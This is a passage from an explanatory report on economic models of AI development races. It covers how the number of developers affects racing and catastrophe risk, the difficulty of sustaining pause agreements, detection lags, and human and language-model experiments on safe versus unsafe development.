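The result also assumes that the newcomer is no keener on the prize than the keenest existing player, because the keenest player alone determines how strict the restrictions can be. Suppose two players with a v of 0.1 face the 6.7% chance of catastrophe from the example. Adding a third player like them lowers the chance to 6.1%, but adding one with a v of 1 raises it to 33%. Each new entrant could be unusually reckless, and that risk could easily outweigh the small benefit of a larger field.

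### Racing for a prize of negative value

A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that more competitors do make the race riskier. They study firms trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

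In the model, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI until the number of firms passes a critical level. Beyond that level, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but the firms race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, published Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

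Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 10 if there is no catastrophe, that the winner's AGI has a 20% chance of causing one, and that every firm loses 100 if it does. The winner's expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12, while a losing firm's is −20. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0, but if someone does, each firm is better off winning than losing. The expected loss of 20 from a catastrophe is the same whether a firm wins or loses, so it doesn't change the advantage of winning, which is 8. That advantage would still be 8 if each firm lost 1,000 in a catastrophe instead of 100.

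*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the timing of AGI deployment as a game with a similar cancellation. The catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so its size doesn't affect when they deploy. In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, a player who loosens restrictions makes the catastrophe more likely and so has a reason to stop. Fear of catastrophe slows a developer only if the developer believes its own decision changes the odds. It may not believe this if it expects a rival to build the same system soon afterwards, and each additional rival makes that expectation more plausible.

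Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how the number of firms compares with the critical number. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because firms spend some of them on safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore help or harm safety, and Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

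Some of their other policy results depend less on the number of developers. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety should lead its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, by contrast, rivals sometimes speed up. A public AGI project that puts safety ahead of speed can also improve the outcome by offering a safer route to AGI and making private firms more cautious. Since such a project is itself a new competitor, whether a newcomer helps depends on its priorities as well as on the number of existing rivals.

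### Safe and unsafe teams in a population

All these authors assume that developers work out their best move. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues instead let teams copy whichever behaviour has been earning more. This is closer to selection in the sense of the share equation.

Groups of N teams race to complete a fixed number of development steps. Unsafe teams move s times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. In a short race, almost all the reward comes from the final prize, which goes to the first team to finish or is shared by those that tie.

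If everyone is safe, each team gets 1/N of the prize. If everyone is unsafe, each still gets 1/N and gets it s times as fast, but keeps it only with probability 1 − p. The teams as a whole therefore do better with safety if

p > 1 − 1/s

and the number of teams makes no difference. It does matter for which behaviour spreads. One unsafe team is enough to deprive every safe team in its group of the prize. An unsafe team, by contrast, shares the prize only with other unsafe teams. Adding up the earnings over every possible mix, Han and colleagues find that safe behaviour is the likelier of the two to take over the population only if

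p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast. Safety is better for the teams as a group if the chance of a setback is above 33%. With two teams in each race, safe behaviour spreads only if that chance is above 78%. The threshold rises to 88% with three teams, 94% with five and 98% with ten. Between 33% and the threshold, teams learn to be unsafe even though they would all earn more if none were. Adding competitors widens that range, but most of it already exists with two teams.

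In the basic version, a setback harms only the team that took the risk. If it also harms the safe teams in the group, the thresholds for short races stay the same, because those teams would have won nothing anyway.

In long races, income from each step matters more than the final prize. The teams share a market of fixed size, while every safe team pays its own safety costs. Suppose the market brings in six times one team's safety costs per step and nobody catches unsafe teams. The teams then earn more in total by being safe only if the chance of a setback is above 33% with two teams, or above 83% with five. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. That conclusion is based only on the teams' earnings, so it would not hold for systems that could seriously harm outsiders.

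### Releasing a finished model early

The models so far concern how fast or how carefully developers build. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study a later decision, whether to release a finished system now or hold it back for testing. They compare two competing firms with the same two firms acting as a single decision-maker to maximise joint profit.

The model has two periods. A firm that releases in the first period learns whether its system is safe and can withdraw it if not. A firm that waits can run tests, though these may miss a fault. If one firm releases first and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other firm enters.

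In one example, tests reveal every fault, and two firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 20% chance that they are unsafe. A firm with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe system and pays 5 in damages for an unsafe one, so releasing immediately loses an expected 0.2 in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5). Acting together, the firms would wait and test. But if the first to release keeps 80% of the market instead of half, going first earns an expected extra 0.24 in the second period (0.8 × 0.3). This exceeds the 0.2 loss, so each firm releases early whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had waited.

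With damages of 5.5, the expected loss is 0.3, and a firm would no longer release first on its own. But if it expects its rival to release, it will release too, because its share of the loss (0.15) would be smaller than its share of the market (0.24). Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". Both firms waiting is also an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. With damages of 7, both wait.

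Competition can also delay a release. When tests are poor and two firms' systems are likely to share the same faults, each firm would prefer that the other release first and reveal any danger. They may then hold back even when an early release would maximise their joint profit. For a given first-mover advantage, firms race to the bottom if the chance that the systems are unsafe is low, release early too little if it is higher, and wait with or without competition if it is very high.

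A third firm would be another rival to beat to market, but it might also test the danger for the others. Comparing one decision-maker with two does not show which effect would be larger. The comparison also assumes that the firm survives a catastrophe and pays for it. Firms in this model switch off unsafe systems only because keeping them running would lose money. That is not restraint as defined here, so the result does not show whether a company would shut down a dangerous system that was still profitable.

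### What a newcomer brings with it

Which assumption fits depends on how the number of developers changes. A merger or break-up rearranges existing resources, which fits the fixed pool assumed by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A government that buys its own chips and starts training frontier models adds new resources and a new source of danger, as in Gan's version with a fixed hazard for each lab. A small follower with almost no chance of winning the prize hardly changes anyone's incentives, though it could still cause harm.

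Most of the formulas treat rivals as equals, so the effective number of developers is a better guide to N than a count of companies. Measured by computing power, the effective number was about 4.5 for the five large American developers at the end of 2025. In that range, another rival adds little to the pressure on each lab. Going from four labs to five leaves Gan's main result at 81%, lowers his alternative hurdle from 8.0% to 7.5% a month, and raises the threshold of Han and colleagues from 92% to 94%. Another equal rival would probably do more harm as an additional source of danger, or by being unusually reckless, than by making the existing labs race harder. Consolidation would change incentives much only if it reduced the effective number to two or one, and if Polborn is right about how people value survival, stopping at two would make the incentives worse.

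| Model | What stays the same as actors join | Effect of more actors |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Range of capabilities and enmity; only the winner can cause a disaster | More danger, except when teams know only their own capability and it matters far more than precautions |
| Gan, main version | Each lab's computing power; the industry's total hazard at a given speed | Each lab races harder, up to a ceiling; more danger |
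| Gan, alternative version | Each lab's computing power and its own hazard | Pressure on each lab peaks at three in the main calibration; total danger rises from one lab to five |
| Polborn | The keenest player's valuation of the prize; the most reckless choice alone sets the danger | Less danger beyond two players if v is below 1; at higher v, danger rises before it falls |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The industry's total resources | More speed and more danger |
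| Han and colleagues, short races | Prize, speed advantage and chance of a setback | Unsafe behaviour spreads under a wider range of conditions |
| Choi and colleagues | Size of the market; two firms, acting jointly or competing | Competition can bring release forward or delay it |

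## Why agreements to hold back get harder in larger groups

The common rule in Gan's model makes the labs much safer, but Gan assumes that they obey it. Real developers could break their word, and any one of them might gain by carrying on while the others waited. Economists know this problem from *cartels*, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high although each could earn more for a while by undercutting the rest. Cartels harm customers, whereas restraint is supposed to protect people, but the temptation to cheat is much the same.

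### How patient the members must be

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets out the standard reasoning. Applied to AI, it starts with n equal developers that share a prize worth 1 in every period. Each gets 1/n as long as they all hold back. A developer that breaks the agreement takes the whole prize for one period. After that, the others stop holding back for good, and competition leaves everyone with nothing.

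A payment one period from now is worth δ (delta) times as much to a developer as the same payment today. This *discount factor* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient developers. Keeping to the agreement is worth

1/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (1/n) / (1 − δ)

and breaking it is worth 1. The agreement can hold only if keeping it is worth at least as much:

(1/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 1/n ≥ 1 − δ, or

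δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two developers, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. It rises because a developer in a larger group gains more by breaking the agreement and has less to lose. In a group of two, a developer that breaks the agreement doubles its income for one period but loses half the prize in every later period. In a group of ten, it multiplies its income by ten for one period and loses only a tenth of the prize in every later period.

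Two members can keep an agreement if their discount rate is at most 100% per period, four if it is at most 33%, and ten if it is at most 11%. A period is the time the others need to notice a breach and respond, so even ten members could easily meet the condition if detection and response took a few weeks.

When shares are unequal, the smallest member is the most tempted to break the agreement. A member with share s stays only if its discount factor, δ, is at least 1 − s. If the five large American developers divided the prize in proportion to their computing power at the end of 2025, OpenAI, with 28%, would need a discount factor of 0.72, and SpaceXAI, with 10%, would need 0.90. Their agreement would therefore be as hard to keep as one among ten equal members, even though the group's effective number is 4.5. The larger members could make it easier to keep by giving the smallest one a better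 deal.

The threshold also depends on how much income members lose by holding back. The formula assumes that they keep earning their full shares, which is roughly right if they pause training but go on selling their current models. If restraint halved their income, the threshold would be 1 − 1/(2n), so four members would need to be as patient as eight who kept their full income. If they had to stop selling everything, they would earn nothing under the agreement, and only fear of what would follow a breach could keep them in it.

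Market growth makes an agreement easier to sustain, because it makes future shares larger compared with what a cheater can take today. In a market that grows by 50% per period, the threshold for ten members falls from 0.9 to 0.6. But an agreement to stop improving models might slow that growth, and Ivaldi and colleagues point out that growing markets also attract newcomers.

### When one breach can settle the race

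This reasoning assumes that there will be later periods in which to punish a cheater. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms, one of which may make a breakthrough that drives the other out of the market. If the chance of such a breakthrough is 20% per period, the threshold for sustaining an agreement rises from 0.5 to 0.63. At 50% or more, no agreement can hold.

In their example the breakthrough is equally likely whether or not anyone cheats. In AI, cheating could itself produce the breakthrough, since a developer that secretly carries on may gain a lead that the others can never close. Suppose a breach has a probability w of winning the whole prize for good, and otherwise leads to the usual collapse. The agreement then holds only if

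δ ≥ (1 − 1/n) / (1 − w)

The right-hand side reaches 1 when w, the chance of a decisive win, equals 1/n, where n is the number of developers. From that point on, no amount of patience is enough to sustain an agreement. If the chance of a decisive win is 10%, two developers can still keep an agreement if they are patient enough, but ten cannot.

The basic threshold may also exaggerate the temptation, since a developer that cheats for a short time would probably not take every customer. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) calculates thresholds for a market in which firms choose how much to produce and a cheater gains only some extra sales. The thresholds are 0.53 for two firms, 0.61 for four and 0.67 for six. The table adds the values for three and ten firms in the same market.

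| Members | Cheater takes the whole prize for one period | Same, with a 10% chance of winning it for good | Cheater gains some extra sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 | No agreement holds | 0.75 |

The threshold rises with the number of members in every column, but ten members in the last column need no more patience than four in the first. Gan's contest suggests that the temptation is modest over short periods. With his main value for contest sensitivity, one of three equal labs raises its chance of winning from 33% to 39% by getting three months ahead, and to 55% by getting a year ahead. But his contest awards the prize only once, so the other labs can erase that advantage only by catching up.

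Fear of catastrophe can make an agreement easier to keep. Suppose a breach starts a race so dangerous that each member ends up worse off than if it earned nothing, by the equivalent of half the prize per period. The basic threshold then falls from 0.75 to 0.5 for four members and from 0.9 to 0.6 for ten. This works only if each member believes that the others will hold back for as long as it does. A member that expects the others to race anyway gains nothing by keeping the agreement.

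### Who would join a binding agreement

Even if a court or a government could prevent all cheating, developers would still have to join the agreement, and a large group can fail at that step. The economist Reinhard Selten showed this for cartels in *A simple model of imperfect competition* (1973). In his model, identical firms first decide, without knowing each other's choices, whether to take part in bargaining. Those that take part can set binding limits on their sales. All the firms then choose how much to sell.

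In Selten's units, a cartel of all n firms earns 1/4 in total, so each firm gets 1/(4n). If one firm stays out, the rest still do best by limiting their joint sales to the same level as before. The outsider gets the high price without limiting its own sales and earns 1/16. Joining is at least as profitable as staying out only if 1/(4n) is at least 1/16, so only if there are at most four firms.

With two, three or four firms, every firm joins the cartel. With five or more, each firm joins only with some probability, and an effective cartel forms about 22% of the time with five firms, about 1% with six or seven, and less than 0.1% with eight or more. Without a cartel, five firms would earn 0.028 each. If four of them formed one, each member would earn 0.031 and the outsider 0.063, so all five would be better off, but each would prefer to be the outsider.

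The drop in Selten's model is so sharp partly because he requires identical firms to behave identically, so they cannot settle on one particular firm to stay outside the agreement. Real developers differ, and some might accept an agreement that doesn't include everyone. Selten also expected the dividing line to move under different assumptions about costs and demand, so there is no particular reason to expect it to fall at four for AI developers.

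In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett studied a similar problem for environmental treaties, which no higher authority can enforce. He asked how many states could belong to a treaty if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In one version, each state chooses an amount of restraint, q. Each unit of restraint benefits every state by 1, and a state's q units cost it q²/2 in total. A state acting alone chooses q = 1. The k members of a treaty also count the benefits to one another, so each chooses q = k.

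The table shows the payoffs with ten states. Without a treaty, each would get 9.5.

| Treaty members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Comparing the payoffs from staying in a treaty of k members and leaving it shows that members stay only if (k − 1)(k − 3) is zero or less, so the treaty can have at most three members. The total number of states cancels out of the calculation, so three would sign whether there were ten or a hundred, and the treaty would cover a smaller part of the problem as the number grew. Barrett found that larger treaties are possible under other assumptions, but mainly when they achieve little more than states would on their own.

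The limit arises because the remaining members keep a slightly weaker treaty going after one leaves. If the treaty collapsed completely, a state that left a treaty of ten would get 9.5 instead of 81.5, so all ten would stay. But the other nine would have little reason to end the treaty, since each gets 41.5 by continuing without the state that left.

AI companies could make such a threat more believable. A company that sees a rival resume training has a commercial reason to do the same, so it needs no special resolve to punish the rival. But resuming would also restart the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent. States that mainly fear a catastrophe are closer to Barrett's case, because some might keep holding back after others had left.

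### What players do in experiments

Firms that are patient enough can sustain an agreement, but they may still fail to reach one. Constant competition is also an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium a group will settle on. To find out, economists have run experiments in which they pay people to act as firms.

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) compared markets of two, three, four and five sellers under the same conditions. Each seller chose how much to produce, and higher total output meant a lower price. Pairs held back output somewhat. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for firms that each pursue only their own profit, and groups of four or five never held back as a group.

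Larger groups seem to fail to hold back even when their members are patient enough to sustain an agreement. In a market where firms choose how much to produce, the minimum weight each must place on next period's profits, relative to this period's, rises only from 0.53 with two firms to 0.61 with four. More time doesn't solve the problem either. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let groups play for 1,200 periods, which was long enough for pairs to move gradually towards holding back together, but none of the four-seller markets held back permanently.

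Communication makes a considerable difference. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) put 168 students in markets of two, four, six or eight firms, with six markets for each condition. In every period the firm with the lowest price sold to all 300 simulated customers, so a firm that cheated by undercutting the others could make every sale. In some parts of the experiment, members of a market could type messages to each other for a minute before setting their prices, but nothing enforced their promises.

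After the first 20 periods, there was a 5/6 chance that another period would follow. If that chance (about 0.83) is treated as the discount factor, it is high enough to sustain collusion among two or four firms, just high enough for six, and too low for eight. Talking nevertheless raised profits in groups of every size. Smaller groups earned more with or without talking, but medium-sized groups gained the most from it. Firms also kept prices high after they could no longer talk, which suggests that open discussion can create habits that last after it ends.

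Fonseca and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with 180 participants who chose quantities instead of prices. When participants couldn't talk, two firms held back more easily than four or six. When they could talk, the number of firms no longer made a significant difference. The experiment had only six to nine markets of each size, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Cheating was also less tempting than in the earlier experiment, which may also explain why the number of firms mattered less.

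These results suggest that going from two AI developers to four matters most when each has to guess what the others will do. If the law allows them to talk, four or six developers may cooperate nearly as well as two. But the experiments also made cooperation easier in other ways. In the two that allowed talk, players saw everyone's choices after each period and ran identical firms. No player could win so decisively that the game ended, and a mistake cost a student a few pounds or euros.

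### The record of real cartels

Known cartels have not consistently been small, even though large groups find agreements difficult. Fonseca and colleagues cite several studies of detected cartels, including one from 1970 that found many of them in industries with low concentration and one from 1974 in which larger groups often conspired. A 2006 survey by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found "no simple relationship between industry concentration and the likelihood of collusion".

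One explanation, based on the laboratory results, is that two or three firms may be able to keep prices high without discussing them, so they have little reason to risk forming an illegal cartel. A group of six has more to gain from an explicit agreement. Counting cartels therefore shows where firms needed to talk, not where cooperation was easiest.

Detection also distorts the count, since researchers can study only the cartels that authorities discovered. Larger cartels may be easier to discover because more people can reveal them. The record shows that groups larger than Selten's four sometimes reach agreements that nobody can enforce in court, but it is weak evidence about how a group's size affects its chance of reaching one, because nobody knows how many groups tried and failed or succeeded in secret.

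A cartel is also more attractive to its members than a pause, because it raises their profits from the first day. A pause costs them money in return for a reduction in danger that they may never be able to observe.

### Two experiments on AI races

Two experiments from 2026 had players choose between safe and unsafe AI development instead of choosing prices. The first, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), matched about 340 people in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more money. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

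The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the points. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules make a small breach very tempting. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 60%, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, it wins the whole prize with a setback risk of only about 7%. It can then expect about 103 points, while its rival gets 8.6. If both are unsafe throughout, they can expect about 27 each. Both would gain from mutual restraint, but only if each could expect the other to respond to a breach.

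Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk made people choose more safely. They found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict unsafe choices either.

The clearest pattern, from a later exploratory analysis, was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. For players who had just chosen safe development and were level with their opponent, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were ahead tended to be safer than those who were behind, but the evidence for this was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Both patterns are associations, not necessarily effects, because earlier moves in a race influenced all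 the later ones.

Every race had two players, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of group size, but it suggests one way that size could matter. If people respond to a rival's unsafe move by becoming unsafe themselves, a larger group contains more rivals who might trigger that response. Suppose each rival has an independent 20% chance of making an unsafe move in a given round. The chance that a player sees at least one unsafe move then rises from 20% with one rival to 59% with four. Whether people would react to one unsafe rival among four, or only to a majority, remains untested.

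The second experiment used larger groups, but its players were language models. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) extended the same game to three, four and five companies and had two small OpenAI models play against copies of themselves. The per-round payoffs in the table follow from the rules of the game.

| Companies | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano | Payoff per round if all are safe | Payoff per round if all are unsafe |
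|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% | −0.20 | 0.80 |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew. The differences between group sizes are hard to interpret, because the companies split a fixed income each round while each company's cost of safety stays the same. In a group of five, every company loses money in a round when all of them are safe. Larger groups also meant longer instructions for the models, and each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races.

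In separate two-company races, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development about 14% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano about 55%. With three companies, GPT-5.4-nano's rate was much higher, at 84%. Pham and colleagues did not match the two sets of races, so the difference could have causes other than the third competitor.

The models' behaviour depended much more on their instructions than on the number of companies. Telling the models they were willing to take risks, rather than risk-averse, raised the share of unsafe choices by about 50 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and 98 for GPT-5.4-nano. It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

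A cleaner test would vary the number of companies while keeping each company's payoffs the same, and would let some groups talk. Neither AI experiment let players make promises to each other, although in the market experiments making promises helped most in groups of four or more.

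## Detecting a rival that keeps going

In the market experiments, players saw everyone's choices after each period, but AI developers know much less about one another. A company that promised to stop training could continue in its own data centres, and its rivals might find out only when it released a better model. The *detection lag* is the time between a rival changing course and others learning of it.

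At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange and work out how far such firms would go before stopping.

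### A ceiling when every stop is visible

In the model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and disappears once both firms have stopped. Stopping ends only development, so a firm that has stopped still earns money from what it has already built.

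A firm has the most reason to continue if its rival's technology stays at its present level. Even then, it would stop once the hazard exceeded the rate at which further progress raised its profit. The first point at which two firms with equal technology would both stop under this assumption is a ceiling on how far either will go. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop. The rival then faces a competitor that has actually stopped advancing, so it stops too.

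Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument works for any number of firms. Each firm that stops at the ceiling knows that the others will see it stop, and the same holds for each of the remaining firms until only one is left, which prefers to stop. Extra firms therefore don't remove the ceiling, but they can raise it, because a firm with more rivals has more of the market left to win.

One of the paper's examples shows by how much. If x is the level of a firm's technology, then

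profit = e^(0.3x) × e^x / (sum of e^x over all firms)

hazard = 0.2 × e^(0.4x)

The first part of the profit formula is a prize that grows with the firm's own technology, and the fraction is the firm's share of it, as in Gan's contest. When n firms are level, a small step forward raises a firm's profit at the rate 0.3 + 1 − 1/n. The ceiling is the level at which the hazard reaches that rate:

ceiling = ln((1.3 − 1/n) / 0.2) / 0.4

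The paper applies this to two firms. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of firms and adds the chance that a catastrophe happens before they reach the ceiling.

| Firms | Ceiling (units of time spent racing) | Chance of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 85% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 88% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 92% |
| Unlimited | 4.7 | 94% |

The first rival more than triples the ceiling, and all later rivals together add about a third. The parameters are illustrative, so the percentages are not forecasts, but they show that a finite ceiling can still be very dangerous. With perfect observation, developers stop racing only when continuing no longer benefits them.

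The paper's appendix varies the hazard in two ways. In the first, every active firm adds to it. The ceiling then depends on the hazard one firm creates alone, because the last active firm would face only that. If each firm had the hazard in the example, the ceiling for two firms would still be 3.5, but the chance of a catastrophe before reaching it would be 95%.

In the second variation, the technology stays as dangerous as it was when the last firm stopped. A firm then gains less by stopping because it still faces the risk. With the example's numbers, a single firm would still stop at 1.0, but for two or more firms the theorem gives no finite ceiling. If finished AI models are dangerous in use, an agreement to pause development may therefore be much harder to sustain than the basic theoretical model suggests. Only switching the AI models off would end the danger, and the theoretical model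 does not include that option.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that there is a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues.

In the worked example, a race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average. Racing forever is worth 1.2 times a firm's current profit per unit of time, stopping alone without ever being noticed is worth 0.7 times, and both firms stopping safely is worth 10 times. If a rival takes more than 15 units on average to notice that a firm has stopped, both firms could keep racing forever, because neither gains by stopping first. They might still stop together, but nothing ensures that they will.

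That condition is easy to meet. Stopping first is as good as racing even with an average lag of 15 units, when the rival has only a one-in-sixteen chance of noticing the stop before disaster strikes. A safe future is worth so much more than a race that even a small chance of reaching it is enough. When the danger is lower, detection has to be better. If the hazard were just over half the level in the example, the average lag could be at most about 5 units, and the rival would need a 29% chance of noticing in time.

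Fast detection prevents endless racing, but each firm would still prefer to stop second, because the last to stop gains a small lead and knows its restraint will be matched. In the example, if the average lag is short, outlasting the rival increases a firm's payoff by about 7.5 times the lag, while each unit of joint delay reduces its payoff by about 7.5. Holding out for much longer than one lag therefore loses a firm more than it can win. In general, the firms overshoot the ceiling by an amount of the same order as the lag, so cutting the lag to a tenth would cut the overshoot to roughly a tenth.

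These results cover two firms. With more firms, the danger lasts until the last rival notices that a firm has stopped. If rivals learn of the stop independently and with the same average lag, the last one learns after about 1.8 times that lag when there are three rivals and 2.8 times when there are nine. A public stop that all rivals could verify at the same time would remove this extra delay.

### A rival that may never stop

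So far, each firm has been sure that the other would stop once it saw them stop. Fudenberg and Koh drop this assumption too and give each firm some chance of being a holdout, which would keep going even after seeing its rival stop. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is a holdout or a willing firm that is waiting, whether or not the rival has stopped.

Their results fall into three regions of trust. With the numbers from the last example and an average lag of two units, the boundaries are as follows.

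| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms always race, even if both are willing to stop |
| 9% to 17% | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
| Above 17% | Stopping first can pay, so two willing firms are unlikely to race forever |

At even odds, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4%. The boundaries are this low because racing soon leads to certain disaster. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the middle region disappears, and firms race unless each thinks the other is at least 38% likely to be willing. Developers who believe the danger is modest therefore need more trust in each other before they will stop.

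Faster detection can make matters worse when trust is low. A firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped loses little by racing until it has proof. If both firms reason this way, neither stops. In the example, two firms that each see an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop can stop together if the average detection lag is longer than about 2.3 units. They can't if the lag is between 0.6 and 2.3, because each would rather wait for proof. Below 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a willing rival will follow almost at once. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement that depends on both firms stopping at the same time.

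The number of actors matters because one holdout is enough to continue the race. If each actor independently joins with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them join is 73% for three actors, 53% for six and 12% for twenty. For twenty actors to match the 73% of three, each would have to be more than 98% likely to join.

The paper's trust boundaries apply to one rival, but they give a rough idea of how doubt about individual members limits the size of a workable group. Suppose a firm treats its rivals as a single opponent that stops only if all of them are willing. With the 17% boundary, a group can have up to seventeen members if each is 90% likely to be willing, but only five if each is 70% likely. With the 38% boundary, the limits are ten and three.

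But independence is a strong assumption, because frontier developers read the same research, face some of the same regulators and would react to the same accident. The middle column below assumes that a common cause leads all the actors to make the same choice half the time, and that they decide separately the rest of the time. Each actor is still 90% likely to join.

| Actors | All join, separate motives | All join, common cause half the time | All join, fully shared motive |
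|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 53% | 72% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 62% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 51% | 90% |

Shared motives make a large group far more likely to agree, but also more likely to refuse together. Motives can also work against agreement, because an actor gains more by continuing when more of the others have stopped. In the worst case, exactly one of ten actors always refuses, and each is equally likely to be that one. Each actor then joins with probability 0.9, as before, but all ten never join. The number of actors is therefore the most misleading guide to whether they will all agree when a single law or scare would move most of them, or when each is waiting to be the only one that continues.

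### How long a breach can stay secret

The patience threshold of 1 − 1/n for keeping an agreement assumed that the others notice a breach after one period. Suppose instead that they take L periods. The cheater then has the whole prize for L periods, which is worth (1 − δ^L) / (1 − δ), while keeping the agreement is still worth (1/n) / (1 − δ). The agreement can hold only if

δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n

With a discount factor of 0.97 per quarter (a discount rate of about 13% a year), the longest tolerable detection lag is about 23 quarters for two actors, 9 for four and 3 for ten. In a large group, it is roughly 33 quarters divided by the number of actors.

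The cheater may also win the prize permanently before the others notice. If the chance of that is w in each quarter, δ × (1 − w) replaces δ in the condition. In the last column of the table, w is 5%.

| Actors | Longest tolerable lag (quarters) | Same, with a 5% chance per quarter of a decisive win |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.8 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
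| 20 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

The detection times in the first column are too long for AI. In Gan's main case the whole race takes six quarters, so four developers that needed nine quarters to notice a breach would find out after the race had ended. The second column is a better guide, although the 5% is only an assumption. Under that assumption, two developers could rely on rumours and product releases to expose cheating within two years, while twenty would have to notice it within about eight weeks.

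### Pacing, and models kept inside the company

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, so it can't resume the race if a rival cheats. A later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

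Whether the firms race or pace themselves depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would reduce the payoff from racing as much as the actual, rising hazard does. In one of the paper's examples, safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing, and pacing can't last. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Faster progress in safety lowers both thresholds, because firms then give up less growth by waiting for it.

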